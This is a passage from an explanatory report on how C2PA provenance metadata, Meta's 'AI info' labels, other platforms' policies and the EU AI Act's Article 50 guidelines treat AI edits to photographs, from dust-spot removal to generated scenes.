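The inserted man could cause a similar problem. He makes the picture a mixture of real and generated elements, which fits the definition of `compositeSynthetic`. But according to IPTC's *New digital source type term added to support inpainting*, that term was not specific enough for pictures that AI has filled in or extended, so IPTC introduced `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` for them. The newer term is the better choice for both the speck and the man. A program that used the older term for the man would happen to distinguish the two edits,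 but a reader couldn't rely on other programs doing the same.

AI noise reduction and upscaling are harder to classify. IPTC gives noise reduction as an example of `algorithmicallyEnhanced`, but also says that "correction or enhancement" with a generative model belongs under the generative term. The developer therefore has to decide whether the tool's network counts as generative. Two companies with similar networks could decide differently, and then only one company's pictures would be marked as AI-edited.

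A 2026 release listed in the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Changelog* (2026) lets users of a command-line tool sign a file as a new original and specify its source type themselves.

The vocabulary also covers fabrication without AI, but under terms that sound harmless. If the photographer cuts a man out of another real photograph and pastes him onto the courthouse steps, where he never stood, the correct source type is `compositeCapture`, a composite of elements that are all captures of real life. A search for generative AI would find nothing, though someone who read the whole manifest might notice the second ingredient.

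### What a valid record can leave out

A camera can record that it captured a scene, but it cannot detect whether the scene was staged. If the photographer asked the officers to walk the woman out again, the second picture would have the same source type, `digitalCapture`, as the first. A photograph of a printed AI picture could also have this source type, because the camera would have captured a physical object.

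Edits can also go unrecorded. Suppose someone paints tears on the woman's face in a program that doesn't support C2PA. If the program keeps the old manifest, the hash will no longer match and a checker will report an error. If it drops the manifest, the edited picture will have no record. The person can then open that picture in a C2PA-enabled program and crop it. The new manifest will correctly list the opening and the crop but not the tears, and its signature and hash will both be valid. A checker will note that the ingredient's provenance is unknown.

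A C2PA-enabled program doesn't have to list every edit. It can use a field called `allActionsIncluded` to declare that the list is complete. If the field is missing, readers may assume that there were other edits. Since version 2.3, from December 2025, C2PA has recommended that programs always state whether the list is complete. A program can also use the action `c2pa.unknown` to record that something happened when it can't specify what.

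How much to trust a list of edits depends on who signed it. Since version 2.0, released in January 2024, C2PA has had a default list of trusted certificates, intended for hardware and software. A signature from an editing program is therefore evidence that the program produced the record, not that the photographer vouches for the picture. The specification also lets a program include assertions, such as a list of edits, that it has gathered but that the signer doesn't take responsibility for.

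Anyone with a suitable key can sign a manifest, so checkers report separately on whether the signature is valid and whether the signer is trusted. C2PA's *Content Credentials JSON (crJSON) File Format Specification* includes an example in which the signature is valid but the certificate is untrusted. C2PA's specifications set requirements for the programs that write and read credentials but don't define how companies implement them (C2PA, 2025). C2PA now runs a conformance program with a public list of products, according to Content Authenticity Initiative's *The State of Content Authenticity in 2026*. This should make careless implementations rarer, but a conforming program can still omit optional fields like the affected area.

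### Lost and replaced manifests

Many viewers never receive the manifest. C2PA's implementation guidance says that platforms without C2PA support routinely remove or corrupt metadata, for example when a social network makes a smaller copy of a picture. A missing manifest is therefore weak evidence of anything, since someone may have stripped it deliberately or just sent the picture through an app.

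C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the manifest in an online repository, if the creator agrees. An invisible watermark can contain an identifier for finding that copy. This seems promising, since a checker could still find Google's watermark in the sharpened Minneapolis frame after people had shared it widely. A repository can also search by *fingerprint*, a code calculated from the picture's appearance that stays similar after resizing.

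Fingerprints usually find near matches, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. The exact hash can't replace this check, because it won't match a resized copy. In the case of the speck and the man, a viewer who recovered the camera's original manifest would have to compare the pictures by eye to see that somebody had added a person.

When an edited picture builds on an earlier one, a program may *redact* some of the earlier assertions, such as the location, but not the list of actions. However, someone can still remove the entire manifest or replace it with a new one. C2PA advises against replacement because it changes the picture's apparent history, but accepts that a publisher might want to hide all the details of capture and editing and leave only its own publishing information. The guidance again relies on the repository to expose malicious replacement. If an impostor puts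 a new manifest on an old video of a riot, a search may turn up the original manifest with an earlier date.

### What viewers display

C2PA doesn't prescribe one display for all Content Credentials. Version 2.3 of the specification recommends four levels of detail:

1. an indication that credentials are present and whether they passed the checks;
2. a summary of how the picture reached its current state;
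3. a detailed display of the relevant history;
4. a forensic tool that reveals every signature and trust signal.

The first level would be identical for the speck and the man. The second probably would be too, because "edited with generative AI" is a fair summary of both manifests. A viewer would see a difference only at the third level, and only if the program had saved the area, the description or the previews. If it had saved the area, a display could outline the changed part of the picture, as the white paper suggests. That would be far more informative than a one-line summary, because people could judge the change for themselves.

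These levels are recommendations, so the same manifest can look different in two viewers. In February 2026, C2PA announced version 2.3 and said users could now see more specific details about changes such as resizing, markup and redactions. But the specification lets software ignore entries from versions it doesn't support, so an older viewer might not show these details. Researchers have also tested whether users understand a detailed history once they open it.

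### How the standard treats the eight edits

The table gives the entries that best fit the definitions for each edit to the courthouse photograph. A real program might choose others.

| Edit | Action | Source type |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Brightness and white balance | `c2pa.adjustedColor` | `humanEdits` |
| 2. AI noise reduction | `c2pa.enhanced` | `algorithmicallyEnhanced`, or the generative term if the developer considers the network generative |
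| 3. AI upscaling | `c2pa.resized` or `c2pa.enhanced` | Same choice as for noise reduction |
| 4. Blurring a bystander's face | `c2pa.filtered` or `c2pa.edited` | `humanEdits` |
| 5. Extending the frame | `c2pa.edited` | `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` |
| 6. Removing the litter bin | `c2pa.edited` | `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` |
| 7. Adding tears | `c2pa.edited` with generative fill; `c2pa.drawing` by hand | `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia` or `humanEdits` |
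| 8. Generating a similar scene | `c2pa.created` | `trainedAlgorithmicMedia` |

Some of the action names are easy to misread. `c2pa.removed` means that an editor took out an ingredient, such as a pasted picture, so it doesn't apply to erasing a litter bin from a photo. `c2pa.redacted` refers to deleted metadata, not to a blurred face.

The source type depends on the editing method, so tears painted by hand get the same source type as a corrected white balance. The action `c2pa.drawing` would at least show that somebody used a brush, but using a brush to darken a corner of the sky would produce the same entry.

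How upscaling will be recorded is the hardest to predict. A website that enlarges pictures with AI while converting them to another format might write `c2pa.transcoded`, because that action includes "resolution scaling". C2PA treats transcoding as non-editorial, and a manifest that lists only transcoding, repackaging or publishing indicates that nobody has made editorial changes. It would indicate this even if the upscaler had given the woman a new expression.

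## Meta's change from "Made with AI" to "AI info"

In 2024 Meta began labeling pictures on Facebook, Instagram and Threads based on metadata that other companies' programs had written into them. A photographer who removed a speck of dust with generative fill got the same "Made with AI" label as someone who generated a whole scene. Meta has since changed the label's wording and position, and the rules about who must apply it.

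### From the Biden video to "Made with AI"

The labels followed a dispute over a video edited without AI. In May 2023 a Facebook user posted a clip of President Biden exchanging "I Voted" stickers with his granddaughter, edited to repeat one moment so that his behavior looked inappropriate. Meta left it up, and the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation decisions, agreed that the clip broke no rule because Meta's policy on manipulated media covered only AI. According to Meta's *Labeling AI Content* (2025), the Board recommended in February 2024 that Meta label AI-altered media that could mislead, instead of removing it.

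In May 2024, Meta began adding the "Made with AI" label to files that contained industry-standard AI signals and to content that the person posting said was made with AI. This policy was broader than the recommendation, because Meta's software checked whether a file contained an AI signal, not whether the picture could mislead anyone. The Biden clip that had prompted the policy would still have gone unlabeled, since an ordinary video edit leaves no AI signal.

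According to its help pages, Instagram required people to label realistic video and audio that they had digitally generated or altered, but not images. Meta still labeled images if its systems detected AI, so whether a photograph got a label depended almost entirely on what was in the file.

### What triggered the label

Photographers soon complained. Peter Yan asked the head of Instagram why a real photograph of Mount Fuji had the label. It turned out that Yan had used a generative tool to remove a trash bin. PetaPixel's *Instagram Photos Are Being Labeled ‘Made With AI’ When They’re Not* (2024) describes a test in which the site used Photoshop's Generative Fill to remove a tiny speck from a picture of the Galata Tower in Istanbul. Instagram labeled the result "Made with AI". When PetaPixel removed the same speck with the Spot Healing Brush, Content-Aware Fill or the Clone Stamp, the picture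 looked the same but got no label.

PetaPixel tested more tools a month later in *This is What Makes Instagram Flag Your Photo as ‘Made With AI’* (2024). Extending the frame with Generative Expand triggered the label, and so did replacing a dog with a kitten. Generative Remove in Adobe's Lightroom did not, even when it erased a whole lamppost, although it used the same Adobe model, Firefly, as Generative Fill. The results differed because Photoshop wrote C2PA metadata after a generative fill and Lightroom's new tool did not yet.

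Photoshop correctly recorded that a generative model had contributed to one edit. Meta's software apparently found that record and displayed "Made with AI" above the picture. Neither program had malfunctioned, but the label was misleading because readers would take it as a description of the whole picture, while the metadata described only one step in making it.

Removing the metadata also removed the label. PetaPixel could avoid the label by pasting the edited photograph into a new Photoshop document. A screenshot of a picture from Meta's own image generator also got no label, although it still showed Meta's visible watermark.

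Some photographers may not have known that they had used generative AI. Pete Souza, a former White House photographer, found the label on a picture of a basketball game that he had taken on film 40 years earlier. According to *Instagram's 'Made with AI' label swapped out for 'AI info'*, he guessed that the cause was either Adobe's cropping tool or flattening the image. A commenter quoted in DIYPhotography's *Instagram is now labeling real photos as "Made with AI"* suggested that another photographer's portrait was labeled because the crop tool fills in the empty sliver that straightening leaves at the corner. That is plausible, since Photoshop offers Generative Expand during cropping, but nobody seems to have confirmed it for either picture.

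Meta also labeled AI noise reduction inconsistently. PetaPixel's *Instagram’s ‘Made With AI’ Tag is Inaccurate, Misleading, and Needs to Go* (2024) reports that photographer Eric Paré got the label on pictures that had gone through an AI noise-reduction program. When PetaPixel later tested AI noise reduction in Photoshop, the label did not appear. Presumably the two programs wrote different metadata.

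### What "AI info" lost

In July 2024 Meta changed the label from "Made with AI" to "AI info". It explained that its labels "weren't always aligned with people's expectations", and that retouching tools had added industry-standard signals to pictures with only minor changes. Partnership on AI's *How Meta updated its approach to direct disclosure based on user feedback*, which summarizes a case study Meta submitted to that nonprofit, also reports that Meta found minor edits were triggering the label, which surprised many creators. Meta chose the new wording to cover content "made or edited with AI tools".

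The new wording was no longer false for the photograph with the speck, but only because it doesn't indicate what AI did. "Made with AI" was wrong for the Galata Tower and right for a generated astronaut, while "AI info" fits both and so doesn't help anyone tell them apart. Readers could tap the label for more, but Engadget's *Meta changes its labels for AI-generated images after complaints from photographers* noted that the menu behind it hadn't changed. The menu gave a generic description of generative AI and did not name the tool used.

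Few people tap the "AI info" label. According to Meta's figures for 29 days in October 2024, the label appeared on screen more than a trillion times on Instagram, and people clicked it or took some other action on it about 60 million times, or roughly once in 17,000 views. On Facebook the rate was about once in 15,000. Many of those views were probably of obvious cartoons that nobody needed explained, but almost everyone will miss the meaning of a label they have to tap to understand.

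Meta announced a more useful change in September 2024, as reported in PetaPixel's *Instagram is Changing How It Labels AI Content, Again* (2024). Meta would keep the "AI info" label on AI-generated posts but move it to the post's menu for content edited with AI. This arrangement was still in place in early 2026, when a Meta help page said users could open the menu to learn how AI had modified a post. However, the metadata often doesn't show this, and the same page warns that changing just a picture's size or color with an AI tool may mark it as edited with AI.

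### Whether small edits deserve a label

The photographers had a good case against "Made with AI". Matt Suess set off at 3:30 one morning to photograph sunrise in Utah's Canyonlands National Park, and later removed a dust spot with generative fill. He told the columnist Dave Lee that the label gave ordinary users "the impression the whole thing was a prompt". Blunt labels may also discourage creators from disclosing their use of AI. LeeYouk and Karahalios (2026), in *Unspectacular Feed*, interviewed a creator who used generative fill to fit magazine pictures to a layout, an edit similar to edit 5 to the courthouse photograph. The creator had never disclosed this, partly for fear that viewers would assume AI had made the entire post and scroll past.

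Lee rejects the argument that Suess did use AI and could have avoided the label by using another tool, since by that logic every edit in Photoshop would need a label. A better argument for disclosing any generative edit is that viewers can't check a photographer's claim that an edit was minor, which is also the reasoning behind the news agencies' flat bans.

But those bans apply whichever tool the photographer used, while Meta's label did not cover the clone stamp, Lightroom's new tool, or files that had lost their metadata. A strict label can justify annoying honest photographers if its absence guarantees something about the photo, but the absence of Meta's label guaranteed very little. Meta seems to have accepted some excessive labeling because 2024 was a year of important elections. That is a reasonable priority, but a screenshot could remove the label, so it was unlikely to stop anyone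 who wanted to deceive voters.

Andy Parsons, who runs Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative, told PetaPixel that platforms should instead say "made with AI" only when a picture is wholly generated, and otherwise let people view the full record of edits. This rule would have spared Yan and Suess the label, but it would also have kept it off the photograph in which a kitten replaced a dog and the courthouse picture with added tears. Adobe sells generative fill, so it has an interest in avoiding stigma around the tool.

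Meta's September 2024 change came close to this proposal and has the same weakness. Data Phoenix objected that widening a real picture with generative fill is very different from adding people who weren't there, yet Meta would now hide both disclosures in the menu. If anything, an added person matters more than many fully generated scenes, because everything else in the picture is real and can be checked. A doctored news photograph like the White House's picture of Nekima Levy Armstrong would have had no label on the post itself, even if its metadata had recorded an AI edit.

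Meta makes finer distinctions for ads made with its own generative tools, where it has more control over what the tools record. Its ad rules exempt immaterial changes such as resizing and color correction. If the tools created or materially edited an ad, Meta puts the "AI info" label in the ad's menu, or at the top of the ad if the picture includes a photorealistic person generated by AI.

### The rules since December 2026

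*Instagram’s AI detection is a mess (again)* (gen-ai.news, September 2026) reported that labeling errors continued. Instagram was labeling pictures after people removed the background with Canva, a design program, while missing some generated images. The article calls background removal a conventional, non-generative edit. That may be true of the method, but cutting the courthouse and the officers out of a news photograph would change it much more than removing a speck.

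On December 2, 2026, Meta extended its labeling requirement to realistic still images. According to KBY Technologies' *Instagram AI Label Rules*, Meta requires a label if someone "could reasonably mistake AI-generated content for a real photo". Meta exempts clearly stylized content (such as cartoons) and minor edits (such as beauty filters, background blur and color correction).

Meta still shows followers posts that lack a required label, but stops recommending them to other people. Accounts that repeatedly leave labels off can lose recommendations altogether. Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*, quotes Meta as saying that creators can restore a post by labeling it or requesting a review. Instagram concedes that its systems "may not always get this right", and Hutchinson (2026), in *Instagram expands enforcement of AI content labeling*,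 expects more false positives.

Instagram now also warns people before they publish if it finds signs of AI, and shows which tool added them when it can. This might have saved Souza some guesswork. A separate "camera capture" label marks pictures taken with Instagram's own camera.

The table shows how the old practice and the new duty apply to the courthouse photograph. The 2024 column is based on PetaPixel's reports for the edits they cover. For the other edits, it is based on the assumption that tools without generative AI left no AI signal.

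| Edit | "Made with AI" in mid-2024? | Must the poster label it now? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Brightness and white balance | No | No |
| 2. AI noise reduction | Not with Photoshop; yes with at least one other program | Probably not |
| 3. AI upscaling | Not with Photoshop's Super Resolution | Unclear |
| 4. Blurring a bystander's face | No | Probably not |
| 5. Extending the frame | Yes, with Generative Expand | Unclear |
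| 6. Removing the litter bin | Yes with Generative Fill; no with Lightroom's Generative Remove | Unclear |
| 7. Adding tears | Yes with Generative Fill; no by hand | Probably, if AI made them |
| 8. Generating a similar scene | Yes from DALL-E or Firefly; no from the online version of Stable Diffusion | Yes |

Meta's new test works well for edit 8 but is awkward to apply to edits of real photographs. Anyone would think the picture with the litter bin removed was a real photo, because nearly all of it is real. The result then depends on whether the removal is "minor", but none of Meta's examples involves adding or removing an object.

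As of August 2026, Meta's rule for video covered any digital alteration, with or without AI. Tears painted by hand would therefore have needed a label in a video, but they don't need one in a photograph under the new rule.

### Thresholds on other platforms

Other platforms use similar words for the threshold. *Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) compared the policies of Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube in August 2026. The table draws on that comparison, with Instagram's entry updated for December. The rows for LinkedIn and Pinterest, which the paper did not cover, rely on LeeYouk and Karahalios and on audits by the publication Indicator. Dashes mark missing information.

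| Platform | What creators must label | What is exempt | What triggers an automatic label | What the labels distinguish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Realistic images, video and audio made or edited with AI | Minor edits; stylized content | Meta's AI tools; industry-standard signals | Generated from edited content, by position (as of early 2026) |
| TikTok | Realistic scenes or people that are AI-generated or "significantly edited" | By implication, smaller edits | TikTok's AI effects; C2PA metadata | Creators' labels from TikTok's own; output of its CapCut tool |
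| X | Nothing, though it prohibits some manipulated media | No duty to be exempt from | Not disclosed | Output of its Grok model from other AI content |
| YouTube | Photorealistic content that AI generated or "meaningfully" altered | By implication, other alterations | YouTube's AI tools; C2PA metadata; an internal system | Some labels are on the video, others only in its description |
| LinkedIn | — | — | Content Credentials in the file | Whatever the available provenance fields record |
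| Pinterest | — | — | Apparently, AI signals in the file | — |

Instagram is the only platform here that clearly presents edited and generated content differently. LinkedIn shows users the provenance fields themselves, so it could also do this whenever a file's credentials record the difference.

Instagram, TikTok and YouTube each apply two tests. They ask creators to judge whether an edit is significant, which is close to a test of content or meaning, but their software mostly checks for signals from AI tools, which is a test of method. A photographer who removes a speck with generative fill can therefore follow the rule by leaving the picture unlabeled, and the platform may still label it.

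### How much AI content gets a label

Rijsbosch and colleagues also tested whether the platforms label what they say they will. On September 21, 2026, they used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted these from empty accounts and checked for labels after 24 hours. The platforms had labeled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61 percent. Instagram labeled 14 of 17, TikTok 10 of 17, X 7 of 17 and YouTube 5 of 8.

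Their abstract describes all the uploads as carrying standard provenance signals, but the two files made with Luma had only a visible watermark. Without Luma, the figure is 34 of 52, or 65 percent, so missing signals explain little of the shortfall. TikTok, for example, reads C2PA metadata but missed both OpenAI files, which contained that metadata.

One reason is that companies put their signals in different places. According to IPTC, Meta's image generator records AI use in an older kind of photo metadata. In an audit that Indicator published in March 2026, Instagram recognized some of these images, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. LinkedIn and Pinterest did best overall in that audit, while Instagram labeled only 14 percent of the files uploaded to it. Instagram's 82 percent in September looks like a big improvement, but the two audits used different tools and the later one had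 few files.

Every file in the September test was entirely AI-generated, so the test shows how often platforms fail to label generated content. It does not show how often they label a retouched photograph or fail to label one with a person added.

To study posts that people actually see, the researchers collected 10,722 from the four platforms in late August, using search words such as "flood", "war" and "trump" as well as terms about AI. Three of them examined a random sample of 500. They counted a post as a deepfake if it realistically showed something that exists or could exist and would falsely appear authentic to a viewer with limited digital skills. The platforms had labeled only 33 percent of the deepfakes on risky topics, and the deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views.

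That figure is less certain than the upload test's result because the sample was small and the authors had to judge by eye whether something was synthetic. They agreed only moderately well on some questions before discussing their differences. They also counted convincing fakes made without AI, such as game footage or Photoshop work, which a system that looks for AI signals would probably miss. The rate is therefore low partly because platforms use a narrower test, based on how the media was made.

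Official data can't settle the matter. EU law requires platforms to file a statement of reasons when they restrict content. *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (Sekwenz, 2026) counted about 153 million statements filed under "synthetic media" between September 2023 and April 2026. Platforms reported removing content in about 130 million of these, demoting it in 19 million, and labeling it in only 1.42 million, or just under 1 percent.

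Sekwenz warns against concluding from these figures that platforms almost never label AI content. The figures count statements rather than separate posts, and they don't show that a platform acted because the content was synthetic. They also don't show how often platforms add labels without filing a statement, which Meta's own figures suggest happens often. In those 29 days of October 2024, people saw "AI info" on more than 360 million pieces of content on Facebook alone. Although that count is worldwide, it is more than 250 times the number of labeling statements that all platforms filed in the EU over two and a half years.

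## The European Union's line between standard editing and manipulation

Article 50 of the AI Act writes the European Union's line between minor edits and manipulation into law, whereas Meta can change its labeling rules at any time. The article makes companies that build AI tools responsible for hidden marks, and professionals who use the tools responsible for visible labels. The two duties have different thresholds, so a picture may need a hidden mark but no visible label, or occasionally a label but no mark.

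### Hidden marks and visible labels

Article 50(2) applies to *providers*, the companies that offer AI systems under their own names. They must put a machine-readable mark on images, video, audio and text their systems generate or manipulate, and make sure people can detect it. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain two exceptions that matter for photographs. A provider doesn't have to mark an edit if the AI only assists with "standard editing", or if it doesn't substantially alter the user's material or its "semantics" (roughly, what the material conveys).

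Providers can use watermarks, metadata or cryptographic records. A C2PA manifest could qualify, but the guidelines don't require a full history of the picture. The mark only has to show whether AI generated or manipulated the file. A provider could therefore comply by using the same mark for a swapped face and for a picture of a man on courthouse steps where he never stood.

Article 50(4) requires *deployers*, the people and organizations that use AI professionally, to disclose that any deep fake they make with it is artificially generated or manipulated. Viewers must be able to notice the disclosure without special tools or extra steps, so a deployer can't rely on the provider's hidden mark. A notice inside a post's menu, where Meta puts some of its "AI info" labels, would presumably fail too. BSA's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), which four technology trade associations signed, proposed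 that the Commission accept contextual menus, but the Commission kept the requirement.

A newspaper is the deployer of AI that its staff use, or that freelancers use on its behalf and under its control. Someone who retouches a holiday picture for friends is not a deployer. A platform that only distributes what others have made is not one either, although the Commission encourages platforms to preserve the marks.

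Deployers outside the EU have the same duty if they foresee that people in the EU will see the content, for example because they post it on the open internet. Taken literally, this rule would cover the White House's picture of a weeping Nekima Levy Armstrong if it appeared today. Works that are "evidently" satirical get a lighter duty, but a picture this realistic would hardly qualify. But a European regulator seems very unlikely to fine the US government.

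Most of Article 50 has applied since August 2, 2026. Systems on the market before then had until December 2 to start marking their output, according to a webinar by Austria's regulator, RTR (2026). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) notes. National authorities handle most of the enforcement.

### The four parts of "deep fake"

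In everyday use, a deepfake is usually a fake video of a real person. The AI Act's definition is much wider, and the guidelines divide it into four criteria, all of which an AI-generated or AI-manipulated picture must meet:

1. *Resemblance.* The picture closely resembles its subject, for example in its distinctive features. It doesn't have to be identical.
2. *Existing.* The subject exists, or plausibly could exist or have existed.
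3. *Persons, objects, places, entities or events.* "Entities" here means animals and other living things, and "events" includes any realistic scene.
4. *False appearance.* The picture would falsely appear to a person to be "authentic or truthful".

The word "existing" has a very broad meaning in the second criterion. A generated picture of an imaginary woman leaving an imaginary courthouse would meet it, because such a woman could exist. BSA and its co-signers wanted the Commission to limit the definition to subjects that actually exist. The Commission declined because invented but plausible subjects can be a major source of deception. That policy is sensible, since readers who believe in an arrest that never happened are wrong whether or not the woman is real. But it is an odd reading of "existing", and the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has final authority over the Act's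 meaning, might not accept it.

The fourth criterion concerns both authenticity and truthfulness. A picture is authentic if it is what it purports to be, including how it was made, and truthful if it represents the facts correctly. If a newspaper generates a picture of the woman walking out between two officers, exactly as witnesses described, the picture may be truthful, but it would still falsely appear authentic because readers will assume a photographer was there. The EU's definition therefore covers beliefs about how a picture was made as well as about the scene.

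An edit can count as manipulation even if the deployer doesn't intend to deceive anyone. If the deployer can foresee that children, older people or others with little experience of AI will see a picture, it may be enough that it would fool them, even if it wouldn't fool an average viewer. Context also matters. Film audiences, for example, don't expect every background to be real.

Some of the Commission's examples are easy, such as a sphinx flying over the Eiffel Tower, which is not a deep fake. An AI-manipulated picture of two real footballers in front of something resembling a stadium is a deep fake. An advertisement showing a real car in front of an AI-generated landscape is not, as long as it doesn't mislead anyone about the car. Although both pictures put a real subject in front of a doubtful background, the Commission probably treats them differently because viewers could take the first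 as evidence that the footballers were there together, whereas few people care where an advertised car was photographed.

### Which edits need no mark

The Commission published its draft guidelines in May 2026 and approved the final content on July 20. It delayed formal adoption until translations were ready (European Commission, 2026) and adopted the guidelines in November. They aren't binding, but national authorities will probably rely on them heavily.

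The Commission describes standard editing as preparing existing content for publication without generating new content. An edit goes beyond this if it materially changes the content in a way that affects its "meaning, style or intent". This is mostly a test of meaning, but the list of examples matters as much as the definition in drawing the line. The table compares the draft's examples with those approved in July.

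| AI edit | May draft | July text |
|---|---|---|
| Noise reduction | No mark | No mark if meaning and substance stay the same |
| Removing dust spots or red-eye | No mark | No mark |
| Sharpening | No mark if limited | No mark if for "enhanced clarity" |
| Blurring faces | Mark | No mark |
| Colorizing a black-and-white picture | Mark | No mark |
| Deleting or obscuring a background | Mark | No mark |
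| Filling in pixels for a new aspect ratio | Not mentioned | No mark |
| Adding or removing objects | Mark | Mark if meaning and substance change |
| Replacing a face | Not named | Mark |
| Changing body shape or skin color | Mark | Mark |

The draft treated object removal and colorization as substantive changes, as a summary by the law firm Covington reported and the draft's own examples confirm. Some of the draft's warnings, such as those against extreme silhouettes and turning a gray sky blue, resembled rules for photojournalists. The July text is much less strict and exempts edits that the Associated Press forbids its photographers to make, such as blurring a face.

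Exempting face blurring is easy to defend. The blur hides information, but anyone can see that it does, and requiring a mark might discourage people from protecting bystanders' privacy.

Colorization is a harder case. The same shade of gray can come from many colors, so the model's choice is a guess, like the eyelashes an upscaler adds. In an old family portrait, the guess hardly matters. But if the picture shows two militias that wore different-colored armbands, a wrong guess could make a man appear to belong to the wrong side. The general test would presumably still require a mark in that case, even though the example contains no such condition.

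Two of the new exemptions, "edge image completion" and pixel filling to adapt the aspect ratio, produce scenery that the camera never recorded, although the definition of standard editing excludes generating new content. The Commission evidently thinks that small additions, such as a few more inches of pavement, convey nothing. That is usually right, but the two examples still don't quite fit the definition.

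The same line exempts pixel filling for "enhanced clarity", which is a fair description of AI upscaling. But that phrase describes an edit's purpose, and the result can be quite different. Whoever sharpened the frame of Alex Pretti's shooting probably wanted clarity, but the tool removed an agent's head. Under the general test, that picture should need a mark because its substance changed. A developer who reads only the examples could reasonably conclude that the output of a "sharpen" button never needs one. Nikon made a similar mistake when it first accepted its winning video as an enhancement of real microscope data.

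Applying a color map to a grayscale image is also exempt. The exemption covers the simple false coloring common in microscopy, but not a model that redraws the cells while coloring them.

### Who argued for the change

Businesses and broadcasters objected to the draft throughout June. The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) complained in its *Consultation on the draft guidelines on transparency obligations under the AI Act* (2026) that the draft covered technical image editing that had long been routine in online shops and advertising. It called for a minimum threshold and exemptions for technical corrections and "immaterial changes". Retailers made a similar case in EuroCommerce's *Concerns disproportionate broad scope AI Act Guidelines on transparency* (2026), giving the example of a sofa shown in a generated living room. They wanted the draft's paragraphs on standard editing,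 substantial alteration and minor manipulation to be clearer. The technology associations wrote in early July that the Commission needed to clarify when AI-modified content requires a mark.

None of these letters mentions blurred faces or colorized photographs, so they show general pressure for a looser standard but not who persuaded the Commission to move those edits from one list to the other. The Commission acknowledges comments on the draft without crediting anyone. The letters' influence is easier to see in the treatment of translations and advertising. DIHK and the technology associations both objected to marking translations, and the July text exempts them. DIHK also wanted the rules to separate what an advertisement shows about the product from everything around it, and the car example more or less does this.

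Broadcasters were mainly worried about visible labels. Sophia Wistehube, a lawyer for the European Broadcasting Union, warned in the EBU's *European media call on the Commission to refrain from unhelpful labelling obligations* (2026) that if labels appear everywhere, "people will stop noticing them". The retailers and DIHK predicted the same. The argument is plausible, but all of them would save money or trouble by labeling less, which is a reason to want evidence for it. The broadcasters and retailers also wanted to limit the definition of a deep fake to content with a real risk of deception. The Commission didn't make intent relevant, but it added much more about context and what audiences expect. Freelens, a German photographers' association, concludes that the final definition is somewhat narrower and leaves more room for discreet, unlabeled AI edits.

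### Backgrounds in advertisements and in the news

Paragraph 116 of the guidelines covers AI edits too minor to make the result a deep fake. It lists color correction, noise reduction, "cosmetic adjustments and enhancements" and small background changes, such as removing a passerby. Whether an edit qualifies in each case depends on how it affects people's view of the picture's authenticity or truthfulness.

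The Commission then treats advertisements and news differently. An advertiser can usually extend a background, or replace it for clearly aesthetic purposes, without a label. But the Commission warns that substantial AI editing of background details in journalistic pictures may harm people's perception of authenticity and truthfulness if it goes beyond "standard technical, editorial practices".

The draft was stricter here too. It described such harm as likely, whereas the July text uses "may", and it made no allowance for standard practice. The change looks like a response to the broadcasters, who had urged the Commission to take account of the editorial standards they already follow.

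The new wording may not loosen the rule much for photographs, because standard practice in photojournalism already rules out adding or removing content. Removing the litter bin from the courthouse photograph is therefore well outside normal practice, but a newspaper could argue either way about whether one litter bin is "substantial".

Tying the law to professional practice is useful because picture editors already know what their colleagues accept. But if enough newsrooms start using generative fill to fit pictures to phone screens, it will become a standard editorial practice, and the case for labeling it will weaken without any change to the guidelines.

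### The Code of Practice and its icons

The final version of the Commission's Code of Practice for marking and labeling AI-generated content includes three icons, among them one for "AI generated" and one for "AI modified". The German Chamber of Commerce and Industry (DIHK) had suggested a common European pictogram because platforms use different labels and people may not understand all of them.

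The icons are for deployers who have to disclose a deep fake. A separate part of the Code covers hidden marks for toolmakers, and Article 50 doesn't require platforms that only pass on other people's pictures to display an icon. Signing the Code is voluntary. According to the European Commission's web page summarizing the rules, *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, a newspaper that doesn't sign can use its own wording but must show that its method is equally adequate. The technology associations feared that regulators would treat the Code as the benchmark for everyone. That seems likely, since a company that follows the Code has less to explain.

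"AI modified" is an improvement on "AI info", but it doesn't show which part of the picture was changed. The picture would get the same icon whether someone had added the woman's tears or a man beside her, so viewers might doubt the wrong part.

The threshold for labeling helps more than the label's wording. Deployers only have to label deep fakes, so if they follow the rule closely, "AI modified" will appear on photographs whose changes could mislead people and not on those that only had a dust spot removed. The icon would then serve as a warning, which Meta's label never did. This depends on deployers not labeling everything to be safe, which a cautious legal department may well prefer to do.

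### Judging meaning by software

A meaning test works reasonably well for visible labels. An editor at the newspaper that publishes the courthouse picture knows the story and the caption, and can consider whether the bin is relevant to either.

Hidden marks differ because the provider's software has to add them. The software has a record of which tool ran, which pixels changed and perhaps what the user typed, but it has no information about the story the picture will illustrate, so it can't determine whether a detail such as a bin matters.

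The provider also can't decide once for each tool whether the marking duty applies. If a system can make both minor and substantial changes, the duty doesn't apply to the minor ones. Generative fill, for example, can make a minor change, such as removing a dust spot from a photo, or a substantial one, such as removing a witness.

One option is to have a model classify each edit. Suppose people use a removal tool on 1,000 photographs, and 50 of the removals change what the picture conveys while the other 950 are harmless. A model that classifies 90 percent of each kind correctly would mark 45 of the 50 misleading pictures and miss five. It would also mark 95 of the harmless ones, so about two thirds of the marked pictures would be ones the law exempts.

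Marking everything a generative tool produces is simpler, and Photoshop already does this with some of its tools. Providers risk a large fine for marking too little, but apparently only complaints from photographers for marking too much. Most will therefore probably mark even exempt edits if they were made with a generative tool. If Instagram then relies on those marks, it could label a photo because the photographer removed a speck of dust, an edit the Commission specifically exempted.

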